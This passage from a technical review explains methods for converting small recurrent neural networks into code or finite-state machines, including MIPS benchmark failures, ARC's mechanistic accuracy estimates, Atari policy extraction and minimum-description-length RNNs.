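The Div tasks are long division of a binary number, starting with the highest digit. A program for Div_3 keeps the remainder r and reads a bit x at each step. The next digit of the quotient is 1 if 2r + x is at least 3, and the new remainder is (2r + x) % 3. The remainder formula takes seven symbols (`rr+x+3%`), one more than the limit. MIPS would probably fail on Div_3, Div_5 and Div_7 even if the networks had perfect hidden states.

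Boolean regression has no such limit, so if MIPS fails on a task that involves only bits, the problem must arise earlier, when the clusters are labeled. MIPS probably failed on Parity_Last4 because 16 clusters can be labeled in an enormous number of ways. It may have failed on Alternating_Last3 because the task needs six states, which is not a power of two. Counted the same way, Alternating_Last4 needs eight states, so this explanation applies to it only if the starting state, before the network has read any bits, is a ninth.

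Evens_Detector is awkward for a ReLU network to compute, even though it needs no memory and its rule, 1 if x % 2 is 0, takes only four symbols (`x2%D`). The output has to go up and down again with every pair of numbers. If the inputs run from 0 to 99, f needs at least 98 ReLU units in a single layer to make all the turns. The search selected a network with 163 units and five hidden numbers, though one hidden number would be enough. This network could reach far more than two hidden states, and MIPS has no step that merges states with the same future outputs.

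### Two affine networks that MIPS couldn't convert

Parity_Bits_Mod2 should be the easiest task in the benchmark. Its description is "number of bits seen so far mod 2", which sounds like the parity of the ones. The network shows that it must mean something else. Both f and g are affine, and the loss is exactly 0. An affine function of several bits can only be 0 or 1 on every input if it depends on at most one of them, so this network can't be computing a parity. It must be counting how many bits have arrived, whatever their values. The correct output is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for every list, and a network can produce it like this:

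```
h ← 1 − h        y = h
```

The failure may come from how MIPS reads a grid from affine weights. The method relies on V, the weights on the input, and ignores the bias. Here the input has no effect, so V is 0 and every candidate step has length 0. Only the bias moves the hidden state. The hidden states are always 0 or 1, so comparing them directly would give the right spacing. It is unclear why MIPS didn't fall back on that, or on treating the two values as a bit.

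Newton_Magnetic is harder, but its three sister tasks all worked. It models a body that moves in two dimensions in a magnetic field, with a separate input force, s or t, in each direction. Its velocities u and w change as follows, both at the same moment, and each new velocity is then added to the matching position:

```
u ← u − w + s        w ← w + u + t
```

The network's four hidden numbers can hold two velocities and two positions. The matrix W has determinant 2, so each update doubles the volume of a grid cell. The correct grid comes from the first two sets of candidate steps, V and WV, but Michaud and colleagues keep the longest candidates. The velocities grow by a factor of √2 at each step, so over ten inputs the longest candidates are W⁸V and W⁹V. This makes their grid cell 2⁸ = 256 times too large, so only one grid point in 256 would get whole-number labels.

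This would also explain why the other Newton tasks succeeded. In all three, W has determinant 1, so steps from a later moment still enclose a cell of the right size, provided they don't lie on the same line. Another possible explanation is that small errors in the weights grow along with the velocities, by a factor of about 23 over nine steps. In that case, a better choice of steps wouldn't be enough. The project's code would show whether MIPS chooses the steps this way.

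### Tasks that nobody expected MIPS to solve

The journal version marks Bit_Palindrome and Dithering as tasks that MIPS wasn't expected to solve, without giving reasons. It is natural to think that checking for palindromes requires storing the whole string, and the network for this task has 18 hidden numbers. But there is a program with three whole-number variables in the form that MIPS produces:

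```
start:  a = 0        b = 0        p = 1
loop:   a ← a + x*p  b ← 2*b + x  p ← 2*p
        y = 1 if a == b, otherwise 0
```

The variable `a` is the value of the string read as a binary number with the lowest digit first, and `b` is its value with the highest digit first. The two are equal exactly when the string is a palindrome. After each of the bits 1, 0 and 1, `a` is 1, 1 and 5, `b` is 1, 2 and 5, and the outputs are 1, 0 and 1.

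Every formula in this program fits within six symbols, so the program has a form that MIPS can produce. But MIPS can only write down the algorithm the network learned, and with 18 hidden numbers the network probably learned a different one.

Dithering, the black-and-white conversion whose network has 81 hidden numbers, also has a short program. The program tracks the difference between the total brightness of the original pixels and that of the new ones, and chooses black or white to keep this difference small.

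### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

Michaud and colleagues gave the same 62 tasks to GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024. For each task, they gave it a list x and a list y of ten elements each, taken from the network's training data, and asked for a formula that turns x into y. They then asked, in a second prompt, for a Python program that applies the formula and tests it on the same lists. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts worked.

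| | GPT-4 Turbo solved | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and the two methods together solved 43. The tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition, the parity of all bits so far, and three of the Newton tasks. The tasks that only GPT-4 Turbo solved include Div_3, Evens_Detector and both tasks that MIPS wasn't expected to solve.

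MIPS's lead of 32 tasks to 30 is too small to show that it is the better method. The two methods had different results on 24 tasks, with MIPS solving 13 and GPT-4 Turbo the other 11, and 24 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 84% of the time. The lead also comes from the linear tasks, of which MIPS solved 19 and GPT-4 Turbo 14. GPT-4 Turbo solved more of the other 41 tasks, 16 to 13.

The test conditions were also very different. Each network was trained on about 41 million examples or more, including any repeats, while GPT-4 Turbo was given very few. The exact number is unclear because the paper's text mentions only two lists, while the figure shows a table with two lists in each row. Ten elements are often too few to identify the rule.

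On the other hand, the check on GPT-4 Turbo's programs may have been lenient. According to the text, a program had to be 100% accurate on the task, but the caption of the same figure describes a check on "the provided lists". If the check used only those lists, a wrong program that fit them could have passed. This is a risk for a task like Bit_Palindrome, where most outputs for a random list are 0.

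Some of the results look like chance. GPT-4 Turbo solved the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not the sums of the last two or three. It also recognised four alternating bits but not three. A model that could apply the general rule would probably solve the shorter versions too. Repeating the whole experiment several times would have shown how much of the overlap between the two methods is stable.

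Michaud and colleagues say that the benchmark can never show that MIPS outperforms a language model. Language models learn from large collections of code such as GitHub, and many can write programs far too complicated for a small recurrent network to learn. The benchmark leaves out all such programs. It also leaves out any task that the networks failed to learn, which removes some tasks that MIPS would certainly fail but not those that a language model would. Michaud and colleagues therefore ask only whether MIPS can solve some tasks that a language model can't. Lad is less careful in the abstract of his thesis, which describes MIPS as "outperforming GPT-4 in 13 unique challenges", although GPT-4 also solved 11 tasks that MIPS didn't.

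The journal version came out in December 2024 with the January results unchanged, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 62 tasks on a newer model. The claim that the two methods complement each other therefore applies only to GPT-4 Turbo. Language models have become much better at writing code since then, and may now be able to solve the 13 tasks that only MIPS solved. A fair test would need more example lists per task, separate lists for checking the answers, and new tasks, because the benchmark, its data and the extracted programs have been public since 2024 and may be in the training data of later models.

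## Small recurrent networks whose hidden states are not discrete

MIPS can only read hidden states that form clusters or a grid. It failed on the three Majority tasks, and Michaud and colleagues attributed this to hidden states that varied continuously even though the inputs were whole numbers. When the inputs are decimals, continuous states are hard to avoid, because two different sequences rarely lead to the same state or to states a fixed step apart.

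*AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of small RNNs and transformers (networks that process the elements of a sequence together instead of one at a time), including RNNs whose hidden states are not discrete. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and was trained on a simple task. ARC is a nonprofit that looks for ways to explain how neural networks behave. Its researchers argue that the field has worked too much on partly understanding enormous networks and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

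### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The inputs are random draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A network with d hidden numbers that reads n inputs has these equations:

```
h_0     = 0
h_(t+1) = ReLU(W h_t + V x_t)        for t = 0, ..., n−1
scores  = U h_n
```

W has d² weights, V has d, U has nd, and there are no biases. The network produces output only at the end, when it gives each position a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score. On the inputs 0.4, −1.1, 2.3 and 0.9, the right answer is position 3, counting from 0.

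A programmer would keep the two largest numbers so far, m and s, and their positions, i and j:

```
start:  m = s = −infinity      i = j = none
loop:   if x > m:      s, j = m, i     then  m, i = x, t
        else if x > s: s, j = x, t
end:    output j
```

This program is correct on every sequence without ties, but it only describes the task. The trained networks make mistakes, and an account of one of them should explain its mistakes as well as its successes. ARC's researchers studied three:

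| Hidden numbers | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | yes | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | in part | 99% (with 22 hidden numbers) |

None of the three networks would have qualified for the MIPS benchmark, which required a network to get every example right in a batch of 65,536. Even the smallest, which is wrong on about one in 13,000 sequences, would make about five mistakes in such a batch.

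### A network with ten weights

With two inputs, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. The network that ARC's researchers built by hand for this case has W = [−1 1; 1 −1], V = (1, −1) and U = [1 −1; −1 1]. After the first input, its hidden state is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). The second step gives:

```
first hidden number   = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)
second hidden number  = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)
score for position 0  = x₁ − x₀
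score for position 1  = x₀ − x₁
```

On the inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks position 0. The hidden numbers can take any value from 0 upwards, but their formulas are exact and short, so continuous states don't by themselves make a network hard to explain.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. It has no biases, so multiplying both inputs by a positive number multiplies the scores by the same number, and the answer depends only on the direction of the point (x₀, x₁) in the plane. The plane divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In four of the wedges, the sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. The diagonal x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, where a₀ and a₁ agree only to about one part in 2,048.

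The network therefore switches its answer along a line tilted about 1/4,096 radians from the diagonal. This makes it wrong in two thin slivers, one at each end of the diagonal, which together span about 1/2,048 radians. Every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. ARC reports that this is very close to the measured error rate.

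### Explaining a network by estimating its accuracy

This calculation is an example of what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights and structure. Sampling, by contrast, runs the network on random inputs and counts the errors. ARC's researchers treat a mechanistic estimate as an explanation of the network and judge its quality in two ways.

The more practical way is to compare its error with that of sampling when both use the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications. Sampling would typically miss the true accuracy by about 2 percentage points with 100 sequences, and by 0.2 points with 10,000 sequences, or 29 million multiplications. To match sampling, a method that works from the weights must be at least this accurate for the same number of multiplications. It must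 do so on average over many versions of the network, because a single estimate can be right by luck. ARC suggests making these versions by adding noise to the weights, which takes little computation.

The stricter test, surprise accounting, measures an explanation in bits. Checking a yes-or-no fact about the weights costs one bit, and so does each halving of the range in which a number must lie. For the ten-parameter network, the researchers counted:

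| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| the signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| whether each weight in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| which coefficient is larger in the four safe wedges | 4 |
| near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

They count a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected its weights. Nobody can measure that number directly, but they find 40 plausible, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal. Checking every wedge would not be acceptable in a deep network, because the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain.

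In MIPS, success means that the extracted program gives the right outputs on test examples. This shows that the program is probably correct, but does little to explain why the network is accurate. MIPS also takes its labels from hidden states collected by running the network, so its evidence about the network comes from samples too. But a person can read and reuse a MIPS program, while a mechanistic estimate might be a long calculation that produces one accurate number without revealing the algorithm. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as "interpretability".

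Deduction can take far less computation than sampling when the structure is known. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a rare output that requires three independent conditions to hold at once. Seeing the output would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. These figures are consistent with each condition holding about once in a million cases.

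### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network already has too many pieces to check each one satisfactorily. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to group similar pieces, and produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation. Both roughly matched sampling, but it is less clear that they amount to full understanding.

For the 432-parameter network, they looked for small groups of hidden numbers that depend mostly on each other. Two of them, here called p and q, approximately follow these rules, updating at the same moment:

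```
p ← ReLU(p + q)
q ← ReLU(x − p − q)
```

Their sum is the running maximum, or 0 if every input so far was negative. Suppose that p + q equals the maximum M before some step. Then the new p is M, and the new q is ReLU(x − M), which is the amount by which x exceeds M, if any. The new sum is therefore the larger of M and x. On the inputs 1.2, 0.5 and 2.0:

| After input | p | q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
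| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

MIPS failed to extract the running maximum from its own network for Max_Seen. Here the researchers could read the rule from the weights without a table of labels, and the rule already includes the ReLU that the MIPS formula search lacks.

Two more hidden numbers, u and v, use p and q:

```
u ← ReLU(p − x)
v ← ReLU(p + q − x)
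```

After each step, v + x is the running maximum, and u + x is the maximum with the previous input left out. When the input 0.5 arrives in the example, v becomes 0.7 and u stays 0, so v + x is 1.2 and u + x is 0.5, the maximum without the 1.2. A fifth hidden number does the same for the input two steps back.

Leaving out one input changes the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest number. The researchers extended this idea by hand to a network with 22 hidden numbers, which computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. Some of the errors may occur because a maximum that starts at 0 can't represent a negative second-largest number. The second-largest number is negative when at most one of the ten inputs is positive, which happens in 11 of every 1,024 sequences, or 1.1%. This is close to the error rate,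 but that could be a coincidence.

The trained network has only 16 hidden numbers, and the researchers found no match for most of them in their own design. Among 11 of the 16, most have dense connections that don't separate into small groups. The researchers also didn't calculate how much their approximations matter, and the errors grow for the more complicated hidden numbers, so they have no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC publicly challenged others to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as sampling does, and said that success on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

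### What readers of the post found

Two readers published attempts in the replies to ARC's post. One of them fitted equations to four hidden numbers, including u, v and the fifth one above. This reader found that, before the ReLU, each is close to

```
a(k) · M + b(k) · max(S, 0)
```

where M is the largest input so far, S is the second largest, and k is the number of steps since M arrived. The equations explained 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The coefficients changed with k in regular patterns. ARC's answer was "Good start!", and the reader had already conceded that this was far from complete by ARC's standards.

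Explaining 99.2% of the variance still leaves a typical error of about 9% of the standard deviation of the hidden numbers, which is the square root of the unexplained 0.8%. For the subsets at 95%, the typical error is 22%. Whether errors of this size change the network's answer depends on how close the competing scores are, so the percentage can't be used to estimate accuracy. The equations also aren't especially compact. With ten possible values of k, they could need 80 coefficients, while the four hidden numbers have 68 incoming weights, although the regular patterns would probably allow a shorter description.

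Martin Keane, the other reader, found that the network gets every sequence right when all but the two largest inputs are set to zero. Its mistakes on ordinary sequences must therefore come from interference by the other eight inputs. Removing almost any hidden number hurt accuracy badly. Keane described the hidden state as moving along a spiral over time, so that its angle records a position, which the output weights convert into scores. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates which of the two positions held the larger number.

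ARC then asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a partial method. After a large input arrives, the pattern of active ReLU units is quite stable. If the pattern is known, every step is linear, so the remaining steps combine into a single matrix that standard linear algebra can analyse. Three directions in this matrix explained 94–98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number came before the second largest, and a single direction explained 87–93% when it came after.

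The method uses a different matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions. More importantly, the function that Keane posted takes only two input values, and the network makes no mistakes on those sequences. Explaining the 4.7% of sequences that the network gets wrong would require extending the function to the other eight inputs. Keane wasn't sure that the result met ARC's request, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for this network since then that matches sampling.

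### Progress on random networks

ARC next studied untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) over random inputs. MLPs pass each input through a series of layers once and have no memory. For a single ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so no sampling is needed. For a whole network, they approximated the distribution of values in each layer by its means, covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order statistics, and calculated how these change from layer to layer.

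At a width of 256, Wu and colleagues' best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of their methods did worse than sampling. They conjecture that the error depends on a power of the ratio of depth to width, which is about 0.016 for their four-layer network. Unrolled over its ten steps, the 432-parameter RNN is like a network with ten layers of width 16, which has a ratio of 0.625. The RNN also uses the same trained weights at every step, while the guarantees assume independent random weights. Wu and colleagues list narrow, very deep and trained networks as open problems, and they expect that trained networks will require information about how training arrived at the weights.

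The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since opened a contest on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC is betting that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director rates the chance that this is true as "less than 50-50".

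### Equations instead of states

If the aim is a readable description rather than an estimate of accuracy, a modest error may be acceptable. A set of equations can then replace a lookup table.

One approach is to limit the network's complexity. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses the AL-RNN, in which only the last P hidden numbers pass through a ReLU. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs gives one linear rule, so a network with two ReLUs has at most four rules, however many hidden numbers it has. The 432-parameter network has 16 ReLUs and could in principle use any of 65,536 rules at each step. The sequence of rules an AL-RNN uses can also be read as a string of symbols, which gives a discrete description of a continuous process.

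Psychologists and neuroscientists use small recurrent networks to study choices. In a typical experiment, an animal or a person repeatedly picks one of two options, each of which sometimes gives a reward. Researchers have usually proposed a model by hand, fitted its parameters to the choices and checked whether it reproduces the behaviour. A standard model is Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value Q for each option and moves it part of the way towards the latest reward r. With a learning rate of 0.3, the rule for the chosen option is:

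```
Q ← 0.7 Q + 0.3 r
```

A recurrent network trained to predict the next choice can find a rule that researchers had not proposed. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, across six reward-learning tasks, networks with one to four hidden units often predicted the choices of individual animals and humans better than classical models. If a network has only one hidden unit, a researcher can plot the unit's next value against its current one, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. Q-learning would give straight lines, so a bend in a curve shows where behaviour departs from Q-learning.

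Disentangled RNNs use a larger network but penalize complexity during training. Each hidden number has its own small update network, and training adds noise to the connections between them. Keeping a connection clear of noise carries a penalty, so training shuts off every connection that doesn't improve the predictions enough. Usually a few hidden numbers remain in use, each depending on few others, and their update rules can be plotted in the same way. The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, and a stronger one gives a simpler model that predicts less well.

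Sparse regression goes one step further and writes the rule as a formula. It records many steps of the network and computes a list of candidate terms for each, such as 1, h, x, h² and hx. It then fits the next hidden state as a weighted sum of these terms, removes those with small coefficients and fits again. Suppose that the fit gives

```
0.002 + 0.698 h + 0.301 x − 0.004 h² + 0.006 hx
```

With a cutoff of 0.05, only the terms in h and x remain, giving a difference equation close to the Q-learning rule. Rounding to whole numbers, as MIPS does, wouldn't help here. The 0.698 could be exact or an approximation of 0.7, and there is no way to tell which from the network. The choice of candidate terms also matters. The running maximum needs a ReLU or a comparison, so powers and products alone could only approximate it.

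The effect of a small error in a coefficient depends on the rule. If the true rule is 0.7Q + 0.3r and the fitted one is 0.69Q + 0.31r, the two values never differ by more than about 0.03 for rewards between 0 and 1, because the weight on past values shrinks at each step. A running total keeps past inputs at full weight, so its error keeps growing. With a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 1, 100 inputs of 1 add up to only 63, but ten add up to 9.56, which still rounds to 10, so a test on ten-step sequences would not reveal the mistake.

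## Networks trained or built to be easy to convert into code

MIPS starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and looks for bits or whole numbers in it. Other methods push the network towards a form that is easy to convert, by limiting the values it can store, penalising its size or restricting its wiring. The disentangled RNNs of the last section do this mildly, by adding noise to their connections. The methods below go further, but most of them make training harder or slower.

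### Replacing the memory of a trained network

A network whose memory was made of discrete units would need no translation, but such a network is hard to train. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss. If the network rounds its hidden numbers, a small change in a weight usually leaves the loss the same, so training gets no signal. A common remedy, the straight-through estimator, rounds the numbers when the network runs but ignores the rounding when calculating the weight adjustments.

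Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, still found it difficult to train networks with discrete memory from scratch. They never got one to play Atari video games well, although ordinary RNNs learned the games with relative ease. They therefore train an ordinary RNN first and make it discrete in a second stage. Their networks are policies, which means that they receive an observation at each step, such as an image of the game, and choose an action. The conversion has five steps:

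1. Train the RNN.
2. Run it and record its hidden states, along with the features that it computes from each observation.
3. Train two autoencoders, one to reproduce the hidden states and one to reproduce the features. The middle layer of each has units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, which makes it a quantized bottleneck.
4. Insert both autoencoders into the RNN, so that all its memory passes through discrete units. If its behaviour suffers, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
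5. Run the new network, list every transition between discrete states, and merge the states that a smaller machine doesn't need.

To get units to settle on 0, Koul and colleagues used the activation function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), whose slope at 0 is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The usual activation function, tanh, is steepest at 0, so its output passes quickly through that value.

Unlike the integer autoencoder in MIPS, a quantized bottleneck doesn't need the hidden states to form a grid. But its codes have no arithmetic meaning, so the result is a table of numbered states instead of formulas. The table describes a Moore machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state.

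Koul and colleagues first tried tasks whose smallest correct machine they knew. In Mode Counter, an agent has to name which of four modes is active. In one version the current observation is enough, in another the observations are useless and the agent has to count steps, and in the third it needs both. They tried bottlenecks of 4 or 8 units for the memory and for the observations, and recovered the smallest machine exactly in 11 of the 12 cases across the three versions. In the other case, with 4 units in each bottleneck, the machine was right 98% of the time and had 50 states instead of 10. Either bottleneck alone caused no errors in that case, so the two small inaccuracies must have combined.

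Koul and colleagues also tested the seven languages of zeros and ones that Wang and colleagues had used. With 16 units, the method found the smallest machine for six of them. The exception was the language of strings in which the numbers of ones and zeros differ by a multiple of 3, for which the extracted machine had 11 states instead of the three needed. The RNN was only 99% accurate on this language, and so was the extracted machine. Koul and colleagues name this language as the only failure, but their results with 8 units also list a 115-state machine for another language that needs only four states.

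### What the Atari machines leave out

The Atari networks were much larger, with bottlenecks of 64 or 128 units for the memory. Even 64 three-valued units have about 3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, but the networks used at most a few thousand. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

| Game | RNN's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
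|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The small machines show features of the policies that are hard to see by watching the games. In Pong, the next state depends only on the observation symbol and not on the current state, so the policy uses no memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so the policy ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions that ends in a loop. The Freeway policy always moves up.

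In Breakout and Space Invaders, conversion reduced the score by between a fifth and a half. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reproduced badly. For example, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the converted network never did. MIPS also builds its tables from recorded hidden states, so it depends on how well the recordings cover the task.

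Merging may also have produced a Pong machine that is right in situations like the recorded ones and arbitrary elsewhere. Before merging, the machine had about 380 states and 370 observation symbols, or about 140,000 combinations. Most of these probably never occurred, because the two counts are so similar that each state may have appeared with only one or two symbols. Combinations that never occurred can't conflict, so they make it easier to merge states. The games were also deterministic, so the test games probably resembled the recorded ones.

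A finite-state machine for Atari isn't a complete program either, because a neural network still has to convert each image into the observation symbol that the table takes as input. Koul and colleagues didn't try to work out what the symbols mean.

Later work, such as *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), has applied the conversion to policies regardless of how they were trained. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts it to extract finite-state controllers for tasks with constraints in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen over time. For one network in that paper, three of the three-valued units were enough, so its controller has at most 27 memory states.

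### Charging for every bit of the network

A network can also become simple because the training objective rewards simplicity. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained RNNs to minimize the sum of two lengths in bits:

```
|G| + |D:G|
```

The first term is the length of a complete description of the network. The second is the length of the training data when encoded using the network's predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a certain and correct prediction takes no bits and a guess between two equally likely symbols takes one. A larger network reduces the total only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description.

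The description encodes each weight as a fraction, with a sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 3/5 takes 13 bits, while 0.6137, or 6137/10000, takes 57. Training therefore favors simple fractions, so the weights don't need to be rounded afterwards, as they do in MIPS. A ReLU takes 4 bits and a step function takes 8. Training with this objective would probably not have produced the 919-parameter parity network in MIPS, because every extra unit and weight lengthens the description.

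Lan and colleagues isolated the effect of the objective on a task in which the network reads a string of n a's followed by n b's and predicts each next symbol:

| What training minimized | Hidden units | Connections | Bits per symbol on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| network size alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| data cost alone | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| data cost and an L1 penalty | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
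| data cost and an L2 penalty | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| network size and data cost | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The best possible loss is 0.258. The empty network in the first row assigns equal probability to three symbols, so its loss is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. An infinite loss means the network gave probability 0 to a symbol that occurred. The L1 penalty, which MIPS also uses, helped here but left six times as many hidden units as the full objective.

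The drawback is that the search takes a lot of computation. The objective is a count of bits, and some of the allowed functions jump from one value to another, so Lan and colleagues couldn't rely on gradient descent. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, copies the better ones with small random changes and discards the worse ones. Each run had 125,000 networks and 25,000 generations, or about 3.1 billion new networks, and they ran every task three times.

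### Networks that count exactly

The network for the a's and b's has one hidden unit, a counter that goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. These are the values in the network after each kind of symbol:

| Symbol just read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 |
| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
| k-th b, with k less than n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
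| n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 |

To get probabilities, the network replaces negative outputs with 0 and divides each output by the total. After an a, this gives 0.7 for another a and 0.3 for a b, which matches the probabilities Lan and colleagues used to generate the strings. After the last b, the only positive output is a tiny one for the end of the string. Because that output is also the total, dividing gives the end of the string a probability of 1.

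The four rows cover every moment in every valid string, whatever n is. This makes the table a proof that the network is correct for strings of any length, with an error below one in a million. Lan and colleagues gave proofs of this kind for six of their eight tasks. The second column of results below comes from training on 500 strings, or 400 pairs of numbers for addition and 20,000 strings for the two kinds of brackets:

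| Task | Accuracy, 100 examples | Accuracy, larger set | Best ordinary RNN, larger set | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, n b's | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | yes |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 96.5% | 100% | 99.8% | yes |
| n a's, n b's, n c's, n d's | 68.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | no |
| n a's, 2n b's | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | yes |
| n a's, m b's, n + m c's | 98.9% | 100% | 98.9% | yes |
| balanced brackets, one kind | 69.9% | 100% | 10.8% | yes |
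| balanced brackets, two kinds | not tested | 99.3% | 89.0% | no |
| binary addition | 100% | 100% | 79.4% | yes |

The scores in the first five rows count only the predictable symbols. The training strings in those rows had at most 22 of any letter whose count depends on n or m, and the test strings were all longer. Lan and colleagues trained 84 configurations of ordinary RNNs three times each on every task, and none reached 100%.

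This comparison doesn't show that ordinary RNNs can't learn the tasks. They trained on the same few hundred examples, whereas the adder in MIPS trained on tens of millions and got every test example right on ten-bit numbers. The brackets are also a harsh test for ordinary RNNs, because the measure in those two rows requires a probability below 0.005 for every impossible symbol, and their output layer can't give exactly 0. Lan and colleagues picked the best network of each kind by its test results. Picking by training results would have lowered their network for n a's, n b's and n c's to 97.6%.

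The addition network is easy to compare with the MIPS adder. It also reads two binary numbers from the lowest digit up, and its units translate directly into three lines:

```
total = c + d + carry
carry = floor(total / 2)
digit = total - 2*carry
```

MIPS found the same algorithm in terms of bits, but only after labelling clusters and searching for formulas. This network's weights are already 1, 1/2 and −2, and a proof by induction on the carry covers numbers of any length. Lan and colleagues trained the network on all pairs of numbers up to 20 and tested it on 62,500 pairs of larger numbers.

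For balanced brackets, a task on which MIPS failed, Lan and colleagues found a network that stores 1 − o in one unit, where o is the number of open brackets. The network gives the end of the string a positive probability only when o is 0, and a closing bracket only when o is at least 1. The proof shows that the network gives these symbols zero probability when they are impossible, but not that its probabilities for the possible symbols are exact. In the data, the probability of a new opening bracket was always 0.3, but the network gives it 1/3 when one to three brackets are open and 1/5 when four to six are.

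### A stack that the search didn't find

With two kinds of brackets, a count is not enough, because the network has to know which kind to close next. It needs a stack, a memory from which it can remove only the latest item. Lan and colleagues built one by hand that stores the whole stack in a single whole number s, written in base 3:

```
open a square bracket:   s ← 3s + 1
open a round bracket:    s ← 3s + 2
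latest open bracket:     s % 3
close a bracket:         s ← floor(s / 3)
```

After an opening square bracket and then an opening round bracket, s is 5. Dividing 5 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the next closing bracket must be round. Closing it gives s = 1, which represents the square bracket that is still open.

The hand-built network has 23 units, while the networks found for the other tasks had 7 to 10. Lan and colleagues doubled the population to 500 islands (separate groups of 500 networks each) and added a remainder function and units that multiply, but the search still ended on a different network. Its total length was 148,497 bits, against 147,804 for the hand-built one. The objective therefore ranks the correct network higher, so the search is at fault. They suggest that part of a stack may be no better than none, in which case small random changes would not improve the score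 until all the parts were in place. They also blame the search for the failure on the four-letter task, since the same kinds of units can count three letters.

### Turning wiring into loops

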